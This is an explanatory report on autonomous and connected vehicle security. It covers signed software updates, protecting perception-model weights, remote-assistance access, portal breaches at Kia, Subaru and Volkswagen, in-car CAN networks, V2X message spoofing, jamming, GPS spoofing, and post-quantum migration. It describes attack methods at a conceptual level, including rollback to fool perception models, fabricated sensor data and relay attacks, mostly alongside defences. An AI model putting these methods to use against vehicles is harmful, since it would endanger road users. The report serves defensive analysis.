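The version numbers prevent rollback, in which an attacker makes the car install an older, genuine version with a known flaw. The expiry dates limit a freeze attack, in which someone who controls the network keeps sending the car an old but genuine notice that there are no updates. If that notice expires after a day, as the guide suggests for the Director, the car will soon detect the problem. The car needs a trustworthy clock for this, which the standard requires.

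Some of a car's smaller computers are too weak to run all of these checks. The standard lets them check only the Director's description of the image and leave the rest to the main update computer.

### What a thief gains from one key

The answer depends on whose key it is:

- **The Director's online keys.** The thief can choose which genuine images a car installs, including combinations that do not work together. They can't add software of their own. If the images carry release counters, they can't go back to old versions either.
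- **A parts supplier's key.** The thief can sign malicious software for that supplier's parts. To get it into cars, they would also have to take over the Image repository to publish it and the Director to order its installation.
- **One of the carmaker's offline Targets keys.** This gains the thief nothing by itself, because the car requires three signatures. With three keys, they might be able to attack every vehicle the company makes.
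- **A key from one computer in one car.** The thief can send false reports about what that computer has installed.

The holders of the root keys can revoke and replace a stolen key, but Uptane's guide recommends a manual update afterwards, for example at a dealership, partly because the weaker computers cannot replace keys wirelessly. A serious key theft could therefore lead to a recall about as slow as the Jeep's.

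Uptane does not protect against malware that gets into software before it is signed. In the 2020 SolarWinds attack, intruders altered a program during the build, and the company then signed and distributed it.

The first version of the Uptane standard came out in 2019, and version 2.1.0 followed in June 2023. Uptane's website reports that several major carmakers have adopted it but names few users, calling the industry "legendarily secretive". UN Regulation 156 requires carmakers in many countries to protect their updates but does not prescribe Uptane's design.

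### Protecting a perception model's weights

A file of weights can go through the same process as any other image. If an attacker changes even one of its millions of numbers, the hash no longer matches and the car rejects the file. However, the weights are data, so a secure boot system that checks only programs would miss a change made after installation. Developers have to include the weights in the check.

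Rollback to an older model is a particular danger. Suppose an operator replaces a perception model with an adversarially trained one. The old model still has a genuine signature, and an attacker who has designed stickers that fool it would benefit if the car reinstalled it. Uptane's standard recommends giving each image a release counter that goes up with every new version. The car refuses any image with a lower counter than the version it has.

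Mismatched versions could be just as harmful. If output 12 meant "stop sign" in the new model but "speed limit" in the old planner, the car would misread every stop sign even though both files were genuine. Packing the weights and the software that reads them into one image avoids this, because a single hash then covers both.

The standard also lets a carmaker delegate signing for certain file names or types of hardware. A company that supplies only the perception model could have keys that are valid just for that model's weights, so a thief who stole the keys could not use them to sign brake software.

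The Director can keep the weights secret by encrypting them for one computer in one car. It encrypts the weights with a shared key, then encrypts that key with the computer's public key. TLS alone would leave the weights readable on every server that stores them along the way.

None of this shows that the model works well. If someone has tampered with the training data, the developers may unknowingly sign a flawed model, and every car will accept it.

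### What operators have published about remote assistance

Seven companies briefly described their security in letters to the Senate inquiry in February and March 2026:

| Company | Link to the car | Staff access |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo | Encrypted, with both ends authenticated | Hardware-backed multi-factor login, on company devices |
| Tesla | Encrypted and authenticated | Hardware-based multi-factor login for any connection to a car |
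| May Mobility | TLS with certificates at both ends | Multi-factor login |
| Zoox | Encrypted, over a private wireless network | Multi-factor login, for approved staff |
| Motional | Encrypted, on a segmented network | Only the access each person needs; login method not given |
| Nuro | Encrypted | "Strong authentication"; method not given |
| Aurora | No details | No details |

Only May Mobility named its protocol, and none of the companies specified its encryption algorithms. Nuro wrote that publishing more detail could create vulnerabilities. Aurora's Interiano offered the senator a private briefing instead.

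Staff logins deserve attention because encryption does not protect against someone sitting at a genuine workstation. MLex's *US Senator Markey probes autonomous vehicle companies about remote operators* (2026) quotes the senator's concern that overseas centres may be "more susceptible to physical takeover by hostile actors". About half of Waymo's agents work in the Philippines, although only its American staff handle collisions and other complex events.

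Several companies limit what someone could do with a stolen login. A Waymo agent's account gives access only to tasks for which the agent has a training certificate, and agents cannot change those settings. Tesla staff can't choose which car they connect to, because internal software assigns them to cars that have requested help. Before a Tesla accepts direct remote control, the system checks the connection quality and the car's condition.

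Waymo reported that an independent audit of its remote assistance in 2025 included cybersecurity, and Tesla is certified under ISO 21434, an international standard for vehicle cybersecurity. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey found no federal standards for remote assistance, and Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that Markey has asked safety officials to investigate.

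An attacker can also cut the link without breaking any encryption, for example by jamming the cellular signal. Waymo, Zoox, Motional and Nuro all told the inquiry that their cars can reach a safe stop without a connection. Jamming the signal in a busy district could still leave many robotaxis parked at the side of the road.

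## What can go wrong when the encryption itself holds?

Attackers can steal a car's data or feed the car false information without breaking any encryption. TLS protects data on its way to the operator's server, but the server then decrypts it, and the company's access rules determine who can read it. On V2X radio, a valid signature shows that a message came from an authorised sender, but the message may still be false. A jammer may also stop messages from arriving.

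### Web portals and cloud storage

In June 2024, security researchers found they could take over the connected functions of almost any Kia made after 2013 if they knew its licence plate. Curry explains in *Hacking Kia* that Kia's website for dealers let anyone register and then gave them a dealer's powers, including the power to change who had access to a car. The attack took about 30 seconds, worked even on cars without an active subscription to Kia's online service, and sent the owners no notification.

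Five months later, Curry and Shubham Shah got into the staff portal for Starlink, Subaru's connected-car service. In *Hacking Subaru*, Curry describes faults in the portal's password reset and two-factor login that let them take over an employee's account. They looked up a car belonging to Curry's mother and found about 1,600 recorded locations from the past year.

The Volkswagen leak exposed data but gave no control over cars. heise's *Stored in the cloud* reports that Cariad, the group's software subsidiary, had left exposed a copy of an application's memory containing the login details for its Amazon storage. A whistleblower discovered the data, and the Chaos Computer Club, a German hackers' association, alerted the company. Techzine's *Volkswagen data breach highlights major privacy risks* notes that the leak affected only drivers who had signed up for online services.

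SecurityWeek's *Millions of Kia Cars Were Vulnerable to Remote Hacking* and CyberInsider's *Subaru flaw allowed remote control of millions of cars in the US* each report that millions of cars were vulnerable to remote attack.

| Company | What an outsider could reach | Cars | Company's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kia | Owner's name and contact details; location, locks, engine start and horn; cameras on some models; only the location on many older ones | Millions | Fix reported after two months |
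| Subaru | Owner's details and part of the billing information; locks and engine start; a year of locations, accurate to 5 metres | Millions, in the US, Canada and Japan | Fixed within 24 hours |
| Volkswagen group | Location data, some of it traceable to named owners | 800,000 electric cars, with precise locations for 460,000 | Reacted within hours |

None of the commands steered or braked a car. Kia told the researchers that nobody had used its flaw maliciously, and Curry reports the same about Subaru's flaw. Cariad had found no sign that anyone besides the club had accessed its data.

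TLS is not designed to control what an account is allowed to do once it has connected. A carmaker could require the current owner's approval before adding a new user to a car, which would have made both the Kia and Subaru attacks much harder. Encrypting stored data does little good if the thief has valid login details for the storage service. The surest protection against a leak like Volkswagen's is to store fewer locations, or less precise ones.

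Staff access is harder to restrict because employees need some of it to do their jobs. Curry points out that an employee in Texas can look up the billing information of a car in California without setting off any alarms. One way to limit this access is Tesla's rule that remote operators cannot choose which car they connect to. Robotaxi companies have particular reason to adopt such limits because their servers can also send a car a new destination.

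### What 413 reported flaws can tell us

A growing share of publicly recorded flaws in automotive software are outside the car. In a study published in September 2026, Srijita Basu and four colleagues at the University of Gothenburg and Chalmers University of Technology reviewed 413 flaws in automotive software. They took entries from January 2022 to September 2024 in the public US National Vulnerability Database and checked them against other sources. They sorted the flaws by the software affected, their severity and the stage of development where each arose.

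About 150 flaws, or 36.2 percent, were in external applications, meaning apps, websites and cloud services. Öz gives 23.5 percent for chips and embedded software, and 14.8 percent for telematics, which records and transmits data about the car. In *Cloudy View of Auto's Weak Spot*, gHale (2026) quotes Basu as saying that the external share had nearly tripled in ten years. Some weaknesses were as basic as passwords unchanged since installation.

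A share can rise simply because something else falls, and that explains part of the change. Basu and Staron (2025), in *Understanding the Changing Landscape of Automotive Software Vulnerabilities*, had earlier sorted a larger set of 1,663 flaws by hand. Their yearly counts add up as follows:

| Software affected | 2018 to 2021 | 2022 to September 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| External applications | 64 | 168 |
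| Chips and embedded software | 903 | 118 |

Reports of external flaws increased, but their share rose mainly because chip reports fell sharply. Chip reports had peaked in 2019, when the database received many entries about Qualcomm products.

These figures count flaws listed in a database, not hacked cars. Nordqvist (2026), in *Connected-car security risks increasingly sit in apps and cloud services*, reports that about 45 percent of the 413 flaws had a high severity rating, but attackers can exploit a flaw only under the right conditions. The US government's catalogue of flaws that attackers are known to have used contained just 17 automotive flaws from the study period. The database may also miss serious flaws like Kia's, because a company that repairs its own website often has no need to request an entry.

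The team also scanned 20 open-source projects connected with automotive software and found 827 vulnerable libraries (ready-made code that many programs share). A carmaker therefore has to track flaws in code it did not write. The 20 projects may not be typical of the industry.

### Networks inside the car

TLS protects a message only as far as the computer in the car that decrypts it. From there, a command may travel over a CAN bus, where most messages have no authentication.

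Bosch designed CAN in the 1980s for computers that the carmaker had installed and wired together, so outsiders were not much of a concern. Every computer on the bus receives each message and can read its subject, such as wheel speed, from the label, but cannot verify who sent it.

Adding authentication later is awkward because a message on the original version of CAN holds at most 8 bytes of data. An ECDSA signature would fill eight messages. Carmakers can instead use a shortened shared-key authentication code. In one common arrangement, a 3-byte code and a 1-byte counter take half the message. A random guess at the code has about a 1 in 17 million chance of being right.

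Encrypted messages require the car's computers to have keys, and a garage that replaces a computer has to install the right keys on the new one. An attacker who takes over one computer can forge messages from every other computer that uses the same key.

A newer version, CAN XL, allows messages of up to 2,048 bytes, which leaves plenty of room for authentication. But Georgia Tech's *Study Uncovers Security Weaknesses in Next-Generation Vehicle Technology* (2026) reports that researchers from Georgia Tech and two other institutions found seven new flaws in the CAN XL standard. Its core rules for sending messages and handling errors also keep every known weakness of the older versions. The team confirmed the flaws in commercial hardware and demonstrated attacks on a test network that imitated a car's.

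An attacker who already controlled one computer on the network could intercept and replace messages, send different information to different systems, or take a chosen computer offline. Several of these attacks were faster and harder to detect than their equivalents on the original CAN. The study did not find a way into the car from outside, so an attacker would first need an entry point such as the Jeep's exposed service.

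Few production vehicles use CAN XL yet, so the industry has time to correct the standard. One manufacturer has already released a fix for its device. The team proposed changes to the rules that would prevent several of the attacks, and recommended adding message authentication and monitoring for unusual activity. Authentication alone would not be enough, because an attacker can force a computer off the network without forging a message from it. *SoK* (2025), a review of research on CAN security, reports that CANsec, an add-on meant to protect CAN XL messages, was still under development in October 2025.

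Carmakers can also limit what a hacked computer can reach. Basu's main advice is to keep the systems that control the vehicle strictly separate from infotainment and other connected systems. If the two must exchange data, a gateway can allow a short list of messages and block the rest. The gateway also needs secure boot, or an attacker can reprogram it, as Valasek and Miller did with the Jeep's second chip.

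### Signed messages that are false

A faulty sensor or hacked software can cause a car to send false messages with valid signatures, because the car's certificate does not guarantee that its messages are true.

Misbehaviour detection tries to catch these by checking whether a message is plausible. Each kind of check misses something:

| Check | A lie it would catch | A lie it could miss |
|---|---|---|
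| Radio range | A car says it is 5 kilometres away, although its radio reaches less than 1 | A false position nearby |
| Movement | A car jumps 20 metres in a tenth of a second, which would take a speed of 720 km/h | A position that drifts slowly |
| Overlap | Two cars report the same patch of road | An imaginary car on an empty stretch |
| The receiver's own sensors | A message reports a car where the lidar detects an empty road | An imaginary car behind a building |

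The strongest of these checks is comparing a message with the car's own sensor data, but it fails for vehicles that cameras and lidar cannot see, which is where V2X would be most useful.

Brecht and colleagues give the example of a car that reports its position as three metres to the left of its true position. The false report is hard to detect because the position is well within radio range and moves smoothly, since the error stays the same from one message to the next. An oncoming car could compare the report with its lidar readings once the two cars are in view of each other, but an error in satellite positioning could cause a similar offset. If the oncoming car treats every three-metre difference as an attack, it will ignore many legitimate cars.

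A receiver can also check whether other cars report the same thing, but a simple majority vote is unsafe because, in a Sybil attack, one car could pose as 20 others that confirm its false report.

When a message fails a check, the receiver can ignore it at once and report the sender to the misbehaviour authority, which may later revoke the sender's certificates. Ignoring the message protects only that receiver, and revocation takes time. A sensible compromise is to let an unconfirmed message slow a car slightly but never cause it to enter a junction. An attacker could still cause delays, but with much less danger.

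### Fabricated objects in shared perception

In experimental systems for collaborative perception, cars share much more than their positions. They exchange sensor data, or the results of processing it, so that one car can detect a pedestrian only another car can see. A dishonest participant can therefore falsify this information as well as its position.

Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2023), in *On Data Fabrication in Collaborative Vehicular Perception*, designed attacks that send crafted data to other cars in real time to distort what those cars perceive. The attacks succeeded more than 86 percent of the time in detailed simulations, and the team also carried them out in real-world experiments. Possible results include hard braking and a higher risk of collision.

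Their defence has honest cars work together to find inconsistencies. For example, if one car reports an obstacle in a space that another can see is empty, at least one of them is wrong. In simulation, the method detected 91.5 percent of attacks, with a false-positive rate of 3 percent. That rate may be too high for everyday driving, because if a car ran one check every second, it would raise a false alarm about every half minute.

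False data is much harder to detect when it differs only slightly from the truth. The attack in *From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving* (2026) slightly changes the position or direction of real objects, rather than adding or removing objects. It keeps each change too small to trigger a defence and adapts to the traffic during the attack. In tests on two datasets, OPV2V and V2X-Real, it caused detection errors more than 90 percent of the time. In up to half of the scenarios, these errors led to dangerous behaviour such as unnecessary hard braking.

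An attacking car could shift another vehicle's apparent position by less than the detection threshold and still make it seem to be entering the next lane. Lowering the threshold everywhere would produce false alarms without removing the problem. The best existing defence caught 11 percent of these small changes, while a new check that looks for anomalies only in the areas that matter most for safety caught 80 percent.

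Signatures do not prevent any of this, but they make it possible to prove later which certificate was used to send the false data, and authorities can use that evidence to remove the car.

### Jamming

No cryptographic method can guarantee that a message will arrive. A jammer transmits noise on the frequency that the cars use, so their receivers can no longer pick out the messages.

Jamming takes little power at close range because radio signals weaken quickly with distance. In open air, a receiver gets a signal 400 times stronger from a jammer 10 metres away than from an equally powerful car radio 200 metres away. Buildings or vehicles between the car and the receiver would weaken the car's signal further.

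An attacker can also overload the receiver's processor. They don't need a certificate to broadcast messages with meaningless signatures, and the receiver has to do some work to reject each one. At a junction where it already has 1,000 genuine signatures to verify every second, a flood of false ones could delay important messages. A receiver can reduce this risk by first running the checks that need the least computation and by prioritising messages about vehicles close to its path.

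Jamming is fairly easy to notice, since the receiver measures a lot of radio energy but receives no readable messages. The car may then be able to get some of the same information over a cellular connection on another frequency. The most important precaution is to design the driving software so that it never treats a lack of messages as a sign that the road is clear. A car that cannot receive messages from other vehicles should rely on its own sensors and approach a blind junction as slowly as it would without V2X.

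Current American robotaxis already drive this way, so jamming V2X would cost them little.

### Replay and relay

Receivers can use the timestamp in a V2X message's header to reject replayed messages, but they have to allow a small margin because clocks differ and messages take time to arrive. An attacker can replay a message within that margin but gains little, since a car's position from a fraction of a second ago is still nearly correct.

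In a relay attack, the attacker immediately forwards a genuine message to another place, so it arrives while its timestamp is still valid. The receiver can detect this from the location in a V2X message's header.

Car thieves use relays against keyless entry, where the signal from the key usually contains no location. One thief holds a device near the key, perhaps outside the owner's front door, while another holds a second device by the car. The devices pass signals between the key and the car without having to decrypt them, and the car unlocks because it has received the right answer from the real key.

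The remedy is to measure how long the key's reply takes to arrive. Radio signals travel about 30 centimetres in a nanosecond, so a key 30 metres away adds about 200 nanoseconds to the round trip. A relay cannot remove this delay because no signal can travel faster than light. Newer keys that use ultra-wideband radio can measure such short delays.

### False satellite positions

The position in a V2X message usually comes from satellite navigation such as GPS. The receiver calculates its location from the arrival times of signals from several satellites. An error of 10 nanoseconds in one signal changes the measured distance to that satellite by three metres.

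Ordinary civilian GPS signals are extremely weak by the time they reach the ground, and they have no authentication. An attacker with a small transmitter can therefore imitate them and gradually lead a car's receiver to a false position. The car then signs that position with its genuine key, and other cars cannot tell whether its GPS was spoofed or it is sending false data deliberately.

Galileo, the European satellite system, introduced authentication for its navigation data in 2025. This prevents an attacker from forging the data, but they can still record authentic signals and rebroadcast them with a delay. The receiver calculates distance from arrival times, so the delay alone can produce a wrong position.

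Cars can check the satellite position against wheel sensors, which measure how far the car has travelled, and inertial sensors, which measure its acceleration and turns. A sudden jump of 50 metres would contradict both. A slow drift is harder to catch, because small errors in these sensors also build up over time. A self-driving car has a better option if it can find its position without satellites by matching its lidar data to a stored map. It should then use that position in its V2X messages too, or at least stop broadcasting when the map and satellite positions disagree.

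Spoofing can also undermine the defence against replay, since many receivers set their clocks by satellite. If an attacker turned a car's clock back by an hour, messages recorded an hour earlier would seem fresh. The car would also reject every genuine message as coming from the future, which should reveal the attack. A separate clock in the car makes such a large change easy to detect.

### Tracking a car through its pseudonyms

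Pseudonym certificates hide a car's identity but not its movements. A car travelling at 15 metres per second moves 1.5 metres between messages. If one certificate disappears and a new one appears 1.5 metres further along the same lane, an observer can easily guess that both belong to the same car. Basic safety messages also contain the vehicle's length and width, which help the observer distinguish between cars that are close together.

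The observer can then work out who owns the car from where it spends the night.

A car can also be tracked without its V2X messages. Cameras can read its licence plate, and many tyre-pressure sensors broadcast a fixed identification number without encryption. The Subaru portal gave access to a year of locations without roadside equipment. Pseudonyms are useful mainly because they stop V2X from making tracking even easier.

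A car can make itself harder to follow by briefly not broadcasting when it changes certificates. If several cars do this together at a busy junction, the observer has to guess which new certificate belongs to which car. But at 15 metres per second, a car that is silent for three seconds travels 45 metres without warning anyone of its position. Changing certificates while the car is parked or waiting at a red light avoids most of that danger, though a car waiting alone is still easy to recognise when it starts broadcasting again.

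## Can vehicles replace their elliptic-curve cryptography in time?

Operators can replace elliptic-curve cryptography fairly quickly on the links between cars and the cloud, because one company controls both ends. Doing so for V2X radio will be much harder, because most replacement signatures are too large for it and cars from many manufacturers would have to switch together.

For years, the main threat to elliptic curves was the quantum computer. A large enough one could compute a private key from the public key, which would let its operator forge signatures. It could also break RSA, an older public-key method based on the difficulty of factoring large numbers. Nobody has publicly demonstrated a quantum computer that large. Post-quantum cryptography runs on ordinary computers but uses other mathematical problems that researchers believe even quantum computers could not solve. In December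 2026, it emerged that AI had found weaknesses in existing cryptography, which attackers may be able to exploit without a quantum computer.

### What officials and companies announced

On December 2, the National Security Agency (NSA) advised the owners, operators and suppliers of US national security systems, such as military communications, to move to post-quantum cryptography immediately. The NSA sets the cryptographic rules for these systems. The NSA and two other US agencies also announced that AI companies had reported discoveries affecting some of the cryptography now in use. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, quotes the agencies' assessment that these discoveries "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". Ollie Whitehouse of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre told journalists much the same the next day, according to Martin (2026),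 in *Chrome to ditch widely used cryptography as rumors of ‘break’ circulate*.

Browser makers reacted quickly. On December 3, Google's *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* (2026) announced that Chrome would stop trusting certificate authorities whose keys use ECDSA P-256 from March 15, 2027. Visitors to affected sites will see a full-page warning. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, is also moving away from P-256 but has not set a date, according to AsiaOne's *Google, Mozilla move to ditch widely used cryptographic standard after NSA warning* (2026).

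In a joint statement on December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI said their researchers had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models (Anthropic, 2026). The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, not in anyone's software. They do not affect the post-quantum standards from NIST, the US standards institute, and the companies see no immediate threat to the public. But both are bringing forward their own switch to post-quantum cryptography by several years, to the first half of 2027. *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the companies will not publish their methods. They have not named the affected algorithms.

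### Is P-256 one of the weak algorithms?

Filippo Valsorda, who maintains the Go programming language's cryptography libraries, concluded on the day of the NSA's warning that 256-bit elliptic curves are likely broken or much weaker than cryptographers had believed (Valsorda, 2026, *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*). The main evidence is a list of algorithms that the NSA told operators to look for in their systems. The list includes all elliptic curves except the larger P-384 and P-521, which implicates P-256 and Curve25519, a curve of about the same size that protects much of the web's traffic. RSA is not on the list.

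Valsorda also infers that the attack runs on ordinary computers. A new quantum algorithm would pose little threat without a big advance in quantum hardware, and the agencies mentioned no such advance.

Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, was less confident that the same list was evidence of a new attack. The NSA's earlier guidance already called for P-384 or RSA keys of at least 3,072 bits, so the list might have looked the same without one. The cryptographer Adam Back similarly noted that the NSA has left P-256 off its approved list since 2015.

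Chrome's deadline moved Hurst closer to Valsorda's view. In *Why your CA is about to have a busy December*, Hurst (2026) found that about 23 percent of unexpired web certificates depend on a P-256 authority. Google's certificate authority, which Hurst founded, accounts for about two-thirds of those. Google is unlikely to give itself that much urgent work without a good reason. But it has not explained the decision, and Martin notes that it may just be following the NSA's guidance.

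The other evidence is second-hand. The security writer Bruce Schneier has heard from "a reliable source" that P-256 is broken, but does not know the details. Mozilla's cryptographers had no inside information. A German blog post, *Die Kurve, die keiner nennt* (2026), quotes them as assuming that attacks with ordinary computers on at least one widely used public-key system have advanced substantially. They think this could be an immediate threat, but only to valuable targets that well-funded states might attack.

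The curve may also be "broken" without being practical to attack. The best published attack on P-256 takes about 2^128 steps, far more than all the world's computers could carry out. Cryptographers would call the curve broken if someone found an attack that took 2^90 steps, although very few organisations could afford to run it. Nadim Kobeissi, a cryptography consultant, told Reuters that nothing the browser makers had done indicated a practical break.

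Elliptic curves of 256 bits have probably lost some of their strength, but the public evidence does not show how much. If the weakness affects all curves of this size, it affects vehicles everywhere, because American and European V2X messages use P-256 and China's vehicle standards use SM2, a signature scheme on a different 256-bit curve.

### What an attacker could forge

If deriving a private key from a P-256 public key took weeks of expensive computing, an attacker would choose their targets carefully.

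A single car's pseudonym key would be a poor target for an attacker who could break elliptic-curve cryptography. Breaking it would let the attacker pose as that car only until the certificate expired at the end of the week, and they could do the same more cheaply by extracting keys from a scrapped car.

The key of a pseudonym certificate authority would be far more useful to an attacker, who could use it to create certificates for any number of imaginary cars. The usual revocation list would not block these certificates, because it works by publishing a car's secret seeds and the imaginary cars have none. Officials would have to revoke the authority itself, which would also invalidate the certificates it had issued to real cars.

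Keeping private keys offline does not prevent this kind of attack, because the attacker starts from the public key, which every receiver has. The same problem applies to software updates if the manufacturer signs them with P-256. Uptane's requirement for several signatures would help little, because an attacker who could compute one private key could compute the others the same way. Hurst gives forged software updates as an example of what a practical attack would allow. This is the worst case for a self-driving car, because a forged update could replace the driving software.

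### What recorded traffic would reveal

An attacker can't forge new messages until they can break the cryptography, but they can record encrypted traffic now and decrypt it later. The NSA warned that adversaries are already recording traffic for this purpose.

V2X broadcasts have little to reveal, since anyone can already read them.

Recorded TLS connections are a bigger worry, because forward secrecy does not protect them if someone breaks the curve. Decrypting a robotaxi's recorded connections could expose where its passengers went and the video it sent to remote assistants. It could also expose the perception model's weights, if the operator sent them in an update without stronger encryption. An attacker could use those weights to design a white-box attack if the model were still in use.

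Cars also use elliptic curves to encrypt their certificate requests. An attacker who recorded these requests and the replies, and later decrypted them, could learn which pseudonyms belonged to the same car. If the attacker had also recorded that car's broadcasts, they could then reconstruct its past trips.

Operators cannot undo any of this later. Hurst points out that upgrading both ends of a connection next year does not protect a copy someone made today.

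### Cars that last 15 years

Abrar and colleagues put the expected life of a vehicle at nearly 15 years and of a roadside unit at up to 20. A car sold in 2027 could therefore still be on the road in 2042.

India's planned V2X mandate will cover many vehicles that last into the 2040s. Governments plan to stop relying on elliptic curves long before then. According to Otto, a US executive order in 2026 moved the deadline for federal systems to complete the switch, from 2035 to 2030. Britain wants organisations with valuable data or critical systems to finish the most important work by January 1, 2031.

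Manufacturers cannot yet buy a ready-made replacement. In July 2026, Abrar and colleagues wrote that no commercial vehicle radio or roadside unit supported post-quantum algorithms in its production software.

### Why most of the new signatures do not fit

SAE J3161, the US profile for C-V2X radio, requires each message to fit in a single block of at most 2,481 bytes. It allows blocks that large only when the channel is quiet, and imposes tighter limits as radio traffic increases.

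The three main post-quantum candidates are ML-DSA (also known as Dilithium), Falcon and SPHINCS+. ML-DSA and Falcon both use problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. SPHINCS+ uses only hash functions. The table shows how large a signed basic safety message would be with the smallest standard version of each, assuming that the header, the message and the rest of the certificate stay the same size as today.

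| Scheme | Signature (bytes) | Message with digest | Message with full certificate |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECDSA P-256 | 64 | 139 | 301 |
| Falcon-512 | 666 | 741 | about 2,370 |
| ML-DSA-44 | 2,420 | 2,495 | about 6,300 |
| SPHINCS+ | 7,856 | 7,931 | about 15,900 |

Messages with full certificates grow the most because a certificate contains a public key and the authority's own signature.

An ML-DSA-44 message containing a digest exceeds the limit by only 14 bytes. Trimming the header might save that much, but a message with a full certificate would still be two and a half times the limit. SPHINCS+ exceeds the limit by much more. Only Falcon fits, and its message with a certificate still exceeds IEEE 1609.3's default limit of 1,400 bytes.

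### Testing Falcon in traffic

Even a message within the size limit can fail to arrive. In the C-V2X mode that Abrar and colleagues studied, cars choose their own transmission times instead of having a central station assign them. Each car listens to the channel for a second, picks a slot that seems free and reserves it for its next few messages. A message of the maximum size takes up all ten of the channel's subchannels for a millisecond. Each car sends a message every 100 milliseconds, so the channel can carry only 100 messages of that size in that time. As the channel fills up, cars are more likely to pick overlapping slots, and their messages collide.

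The team simulated ECDSA and Falcon at six traffic levels, from A (free-flowing) to F (jammed), each with and without a clear line of sight. That made 24 scenarios.

With a clear line of sight, ECDSA met the 90 percent delivery target through level C (30 vehicles per kilometre), but Falcon met it only at level A, the lightest traffic in the simulation. When buildings blocked the signal, both missed the target at every level.

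Delay was not the problem, since Falcon messages took about 52 milliseconds on average and 95 percent of those that arrived did so within 98 milliseconds. Computing power does not seem to be the main obstacle either. Abrar and colleagues cite an earlier test in which an automotive processor verified Falcon signatures fast enough for V2X, although the time it took to generate keys varied a lot.

The simulation covered only basic safety messages. Roadside units send most of their messages less often, so larger signatures on those messages would cause less congestion. An ML-DSA signature would still be too large for the block.

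### The NSA names one algorithm and the radio fits another

The NSA's rules for national security systems, CNSA 2.0, allow only ML-DSA-87 for general-purpose signatures. This is the largest version of ML-DSA, and its signatures are 4,627 bytes. CNSA 2.0 does not include Falcon, which was also not among the standards that NIST completed in 2024.

Carmakers can choose Falcon because these rules do not bind them. But chipmakers have good reason to prioritize what governments have to buy, so carmakers may wait longer for Falcon hardware.

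Choosing an algorithm mainly because it is small is also risky. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes an attack on HAWK, another lattice-based signature scheme and a candidate for standardisation that had been through two rounds of expert review. Claude Mythos Preview, an AI model, found the attack in about 60 hours. It halved HAWK's effective key length, so HAWK would now need keys twice as large for the same security, which removes much of its appeal. If carmakers had already built HAWK into their chips, they would have had to start again.

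Around the beginning of December, Anthropic also published a result, separate from the discoveries that prompted the NSA's warning, that slightly weakens the mathematics behind ML-DSA. Otto reports that the method does not break the standard in practice, and Valsorda calls it completely theoretical. The result is still a reason to build cars that can use more than one algorithm.

### Ways to make the signatures fit

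Abrar and colleagues describe a proposal by Kim and Seo (2023) to split one signature across several consecutive messages. This gets around the block limit, but the car still has to send all the bytes, and the receiver can't verify anything until every piece arrives. If each message has a 90 percent chance of arriving, two pieces will both arrive 81 percent of the time, and three pieces will all arrive 73 percent of the time.

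Cars could send less data by sharing their certificates less often. They now send the full certificate twice a second, mostly to neighbours that already have it. Twardokus and colleagues (2024) cut these repeats and tested the method on real DSRC radios, but not on C-V2X. The saving is modest with Falcon, because most of the extra data is in the signatures. A newly arrived car would also wait longer before it could verify its neighbours' messages.

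Chen and colleagues propose hybrid certificates. The authority signs the certificate with a post-quantum algorithm, but the certificate still contains an elliptic-curve key, which the car uses to sign its messages. Only messages that include a full certificate get larger. The authorities' own certificates and the cars' enrolment certificates would be entirely post-quantum, since they travel over links without the 1,400-byte limit.

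Vehicles could move to a larger elliptic curve, P-384. It is not post-quantum, but the NSA still accepts it for root authorities as an interim measure, and Valsorda thinks it might be safe for now. The 2022 edition of IEEE 1609.2 already defines signatures on it. These signatures would be only 32 bytes longer than those on P-256, and butterfly keys, which let a car get years of certificates with one request, would still work. But P-384 signatures take longer to verify, and cars already on the road may have chips that speed up only P-256.

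The next table compares the load from 100 cars that each send ten messages a second. Every fifth message includes the certificate unless stated otherwise.

| Option | Average message (bytes) | Total load (megabits a second) |
|---|---|---|
| ECDSA P-256 | 171 | 1.4 |
| ECDSA P-384 | about 210 | 1.7 |
| Hybrid certificate with a Falcon signature | about 290 | 2.3 |
| Falcon, certificate in every tenth message | about 900 | 7.2 |
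| Falcon | about 1,070 | 8.5 |

Based on these numbers, hybrid certificates look like the best compromise if the authority signs them with Falcon. With an ML-DSA-44 signature, the message containing the certificate would be about 2,660 bytes and would not fit. Abrar and colleagues cite a 2024 field test in which vehicle radios used hybrid certificates with Falcon in a live deployment.

### Do short-lived certificates still help?

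A car with a hybrid certificate still has an elliptic-curve key. Chen and colleagues argue that this is acceptable because pseudonym certificates expire quickly and authorities could make them expire even sooner as quantum computers improve.

A certificate is safe if it expires before an attacker can compute its key, whatever type of computer they use. If computing the key takes a month, a certificate valid for one week is safe. If it takes a day, the attacker has most of the week left to use the key, and authorities would have to return to something like the five-minute certificates of the early US trial, which each car needed in very large numbers.

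An undisclosed attack makes it hard to choose a safe lifetime. Authorities can follow much of the progress in quantum computing and adjust the lifetime accordingly, but they don't know how long the undisclosed attack takes or who else has found it.

They also don't know whether each key takes the attacker the same effort to break. Everyone who uses P-256 shares the same curve and starting point, G. In some attacks on older key-exchange methods, most of the work depends only on such shared numbers, so the attacker can do it once and then break individual keys quickly. If the new attack works like this, even very short key lifetimes might not help much.

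The way cars receive certificates could also give the attacker a head start. A car may store certificates for up to three years before using them. Outsiders should not see a certificate's public key until the car first broadcasts it, but an attacker who decrypts a recorded delivery could start working on the key much earlier. Authorities should therefore move these deliveries to post-quantum encryption soon, which is fairly easy because the deliveries don't have to fit into a V2X message.

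Hybrid certificates would still be worthwhile if breaking each key continued to take substantial resources. They protect the authorities' keys, so an attacker could no longer forge certificates for thousands of nonexistent cars and would have to break the keys of real ones.

### Cloud links can change sooner

TLS already has a widely used post-quantum option for agreeing on keys, called X25519MLKEM768. It combines an exchange on Curve25519 with ML-KEM, NIST's post-quantum standard for establishing a shared secret:

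1. The car sends its usual point, xG, together with an ML-KEM public key.
2. The server replies with yG and uses the ML-KEM key to encrypt a second secret for the car.
3. Both sides derive their encryption keys from the two secrets together, so an eavesdropper would have to break both methods.

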